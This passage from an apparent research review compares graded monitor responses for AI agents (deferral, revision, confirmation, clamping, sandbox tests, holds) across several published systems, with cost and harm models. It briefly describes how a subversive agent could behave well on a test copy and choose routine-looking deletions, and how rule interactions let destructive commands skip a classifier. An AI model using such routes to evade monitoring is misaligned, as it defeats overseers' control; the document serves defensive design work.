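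AARM also limits how deferral can fail. By default, it denies a deferred action if nobody resolves it in time, whereas Railway lets the deletion go ahead when its 48-hour window ends. In the model, denying at the deadline lowers both *u* and *h*, so it suits actions that would do more damage than delaying them would. AARM also holds any action that depends on a deferred one, and denies new actions once too many are waiting.

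NEXUS gives its score a limited role between the rules. The system works down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

1. If the plan has two or more critical violations, block it.
2. If it has one critical violation and a score of at least 0.75, block it.
3. If it has one critical violation and a lower score, ask the user to confirm.
4. If it has a high-severity violation, ask the user to confirm.
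5. If it has a medium-severity violation, ask the agent to revise the plan.
6. If the score is at least 0.70, ask the user to confirm.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

Hossain and colleagues also define a loss function for tuning the thresholds. It assigns a penalty of 0.1 to a revision, 0.3 to a confirmation and 1 to a block. It includes harm only when the monitor allows an unsafe plan, which assumes that users and revising agents catch every unsafe plan sent to them. A system that minimised this loss would never block, because a revision has a lower penalty and is treated as equally safe. NEXUS does block, but only because its developers fixed the order by hand.

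Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. If refusal is the model's most probable answer, the system refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two answers with a threshold τ:

execute if *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)) ≥ τ, and ask otherwise

A developer can raise τ to make the system ask more often, but no setting of τ can turn a refusal into an execution. The τ that gave the fewest errors was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service. This error count gives equal weight to an unnecessary question and a wrongly executed action. If failing to ask can do a hundred times as much harm as asking unnecessarily, τ should be higher.

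### Do more options help?

No one seems to have directly measured whether graded responses do better than a good allow-or-block system with the same agents and tasks, though there are results on related questions.

NEXUS chose the intended response for 64% of its test plans, compared with 37% for its rules alone. But both versions used all four responses and were equally good at telling safe plans from unsafe ones. The whole gain came from 35 plans that the score moved from confirmation to blocking. On a harder test of 200 plans, written without reference to the rules, NEXUS chose the intended response 43.5% of the time. It never chose revision, although that was the intended response for 40 of the plans, and it allowed 15 of those 40 to run unchanged.

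Chen and colleagues' model agreed with the reference labels on 91% of actions, against 73% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they tested. Part of this gap is probably because only their model had been trained on the labelling scheme. On an email service that neither model had seen, theirs scored 85% and Opus 81%. Agreement with the labels doesn't measure how much harm an "ask" would prevent.

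*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from AWS, comes closer to showing what a middle option could add. The researchers trained a model to judge tool calls on five levels (pass, monitor, verify, modify and block), but the trained model used only pass, verify and block. They didn't test whether five levels work better than two, but they calculated what would happen if "verify" also stopped the call.

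| Calls that the system stops | Attacks that succeed | Harmless sessions with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| Those marked "block" | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Those marked "verify" or "block" | 3.0% | 12.5% |

With only two options, a developer has to choose one of these rows. Adding a "verify" option can improve on them, but how much depends on the reviewer. A perfect reviewer of the "verify" calls could reduce successful attacks to about 3% while blocking no more than 7.5% of harmless sessions. If the reviewer stopped only 13.6% of harmful calls, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 7.5% of attacks would still succeed.

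Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent sessions to see when their classes would have triggered an approval request. They also simulated letting the agent add text to a file without asking, after first saving the file's earlier state. Of 59 additions, 15 qualified for this treatment, and the simulation restored all 15 files exactly. But 14 of the 15 were in sessions where an attacker had injected instructions, so saving first would have prevented only one interruption for ordinary users.

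A comparison also depends on what counts as an allow-or-block system. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a monitor for agents that operate a computer. When the monitor blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent proposes another. This is effectively resampling, and a fair test of graded responses would have to include it in the allow-or-block system. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their field's nine main claims as very low certainty, so developers should be wary of taking values of *u* and *h* from any one study.

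### Clamp, test, then hold

A system can also apply several responses to the same action. Suppose a shop's agent proposes deleting 5,000 abandoned shopping carts. The monitor first caps the deletions at 1,000 a day. The system then runs the deletion on a copy of the database, where a program checks whether any of the carts belong to a paid order. If none do, the system holds the real deletion until morning so that staff can review the result.

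The clamp should come before the test, because otherwise the system might delete a set of carts that nobody had tested. The test should come before the hold, so that staff can see what the deletion did to the copy and don't spend time reviewing deletions that the test would reject.

Cost is another reason to put automatic checks first. If two independent checks can each stop an action, it is cheaper to start with the one that has the lower ratio of cost to probability of stopping the action. A rule that costs a tenth of a cent and stops 1% of actions has a ratio of $0.10. A reviewer who costs $1 and stops 5% has a ratio of $20, so the rule should go first even though it stops fewer actions.

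The model can estimate what a combination of responses is worth by multiplying their shares of value and, if the responses fail independently, their shares of harm. These numbers are also invented, with *V* and *H* still at $10 and $1,000.

| Response | Value preserved | Harm let through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 90% | 50% | $0 |
| Test on a copy | 95% | 40% | $0.50 |
| Hold before the deletion | 90% | 30% | $1 |
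| All three | 77% | 6% | $1.50 |

The combination is better than blocking until *q* reaches about 9%, compared with 2.6% for the delay alone. About 8% of the flagged calls in the earlier example were harmful, so the combination could keep some of the value that blocking would lose. But if the hold misses only harm that the test also misses, the combination lets through 15% of the harm instead of 6%, and blocking becomes better once *q* is above about 4%.

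A subversive agent might behave well on the copy and choose deletions that look routine. If the test then stops nothing and the hold stops only 10% of the harm, the clamp alone is worth more than all three together at any *q* where either option is better than blocking. The test and the hold still take time and lose some good actions, but they no longer stop enough harm to make up for it.

A system that combines responses can also choose among them by type of action. *Parallax* (2026) takes a snapshot before any destructive change to systems it controls, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside them, such as sending an email. This avoids asking a person about changes that the system can undo.

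### Is the system still predictable?

A reasonable objection to graded responses is that they make a system harder to predict and audit. A monitor that can only allow or block each call can treat a series of ten calls in 1,024 ways. Adding the five graded responses raises that to about 282 million. Nobody needs to test every combination, but rules that are sensible on their own can still work badly together.

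Under NEXUS's list, for example, a plan with a score of 0.9 and no violations goes to the user for confirmation. Adding a wildcard, so that the plan covers many files at once, counts as a medium-severity violation. The plan then matches the fifth line before it reaches the sixth, so it goes back to the agent for revision instead. The wildcard doesn't affect the score, so a broader and probably riskier plan gets a response that doesn't involve the user.

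Claude Code's settings can interact in similar ways. Anthropic warns that one developer's exception can override an organisation's soft block. A rule that requires approval for one command may miss the same operation written differently. Commands that match a narrow "allow" rule also skip the classifier by default, so a command can run with a destructive argument unchecked by the classifier. Anthropic's guide identifies which settings are firm boundaries, but a developer has to read it carefully to know which check will decide a given call.

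The objection is strongest against responses that a monitor rarely chooses or chooses badly. AgentPolicyForge's trained model never used two of its five levels, and NEXUS never chose revision on its harder test. Removing these unused options would make either system easier to understand with little loss. A fixed daily cap or an automatic backup adds much less uncertainty because it does the same thing every time.

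Detailed records make the system's choices easier to audit. Errico requires a signed receipt for every action, with the rule that matched, the reason for the decision and the outcome, and another receipt when somebody resolves a deferred action. If the log also keeps the original version of any clamped or rewritten call, an auditor can tell whether the agent or the monitor chose the final amount.

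Developers can also run recorded calls through a new set of rules before using it, to see which responses change. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 broadly similar checks on their classifier, and it passed them all. However, they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks could find mistakes in the software but not in the rules.
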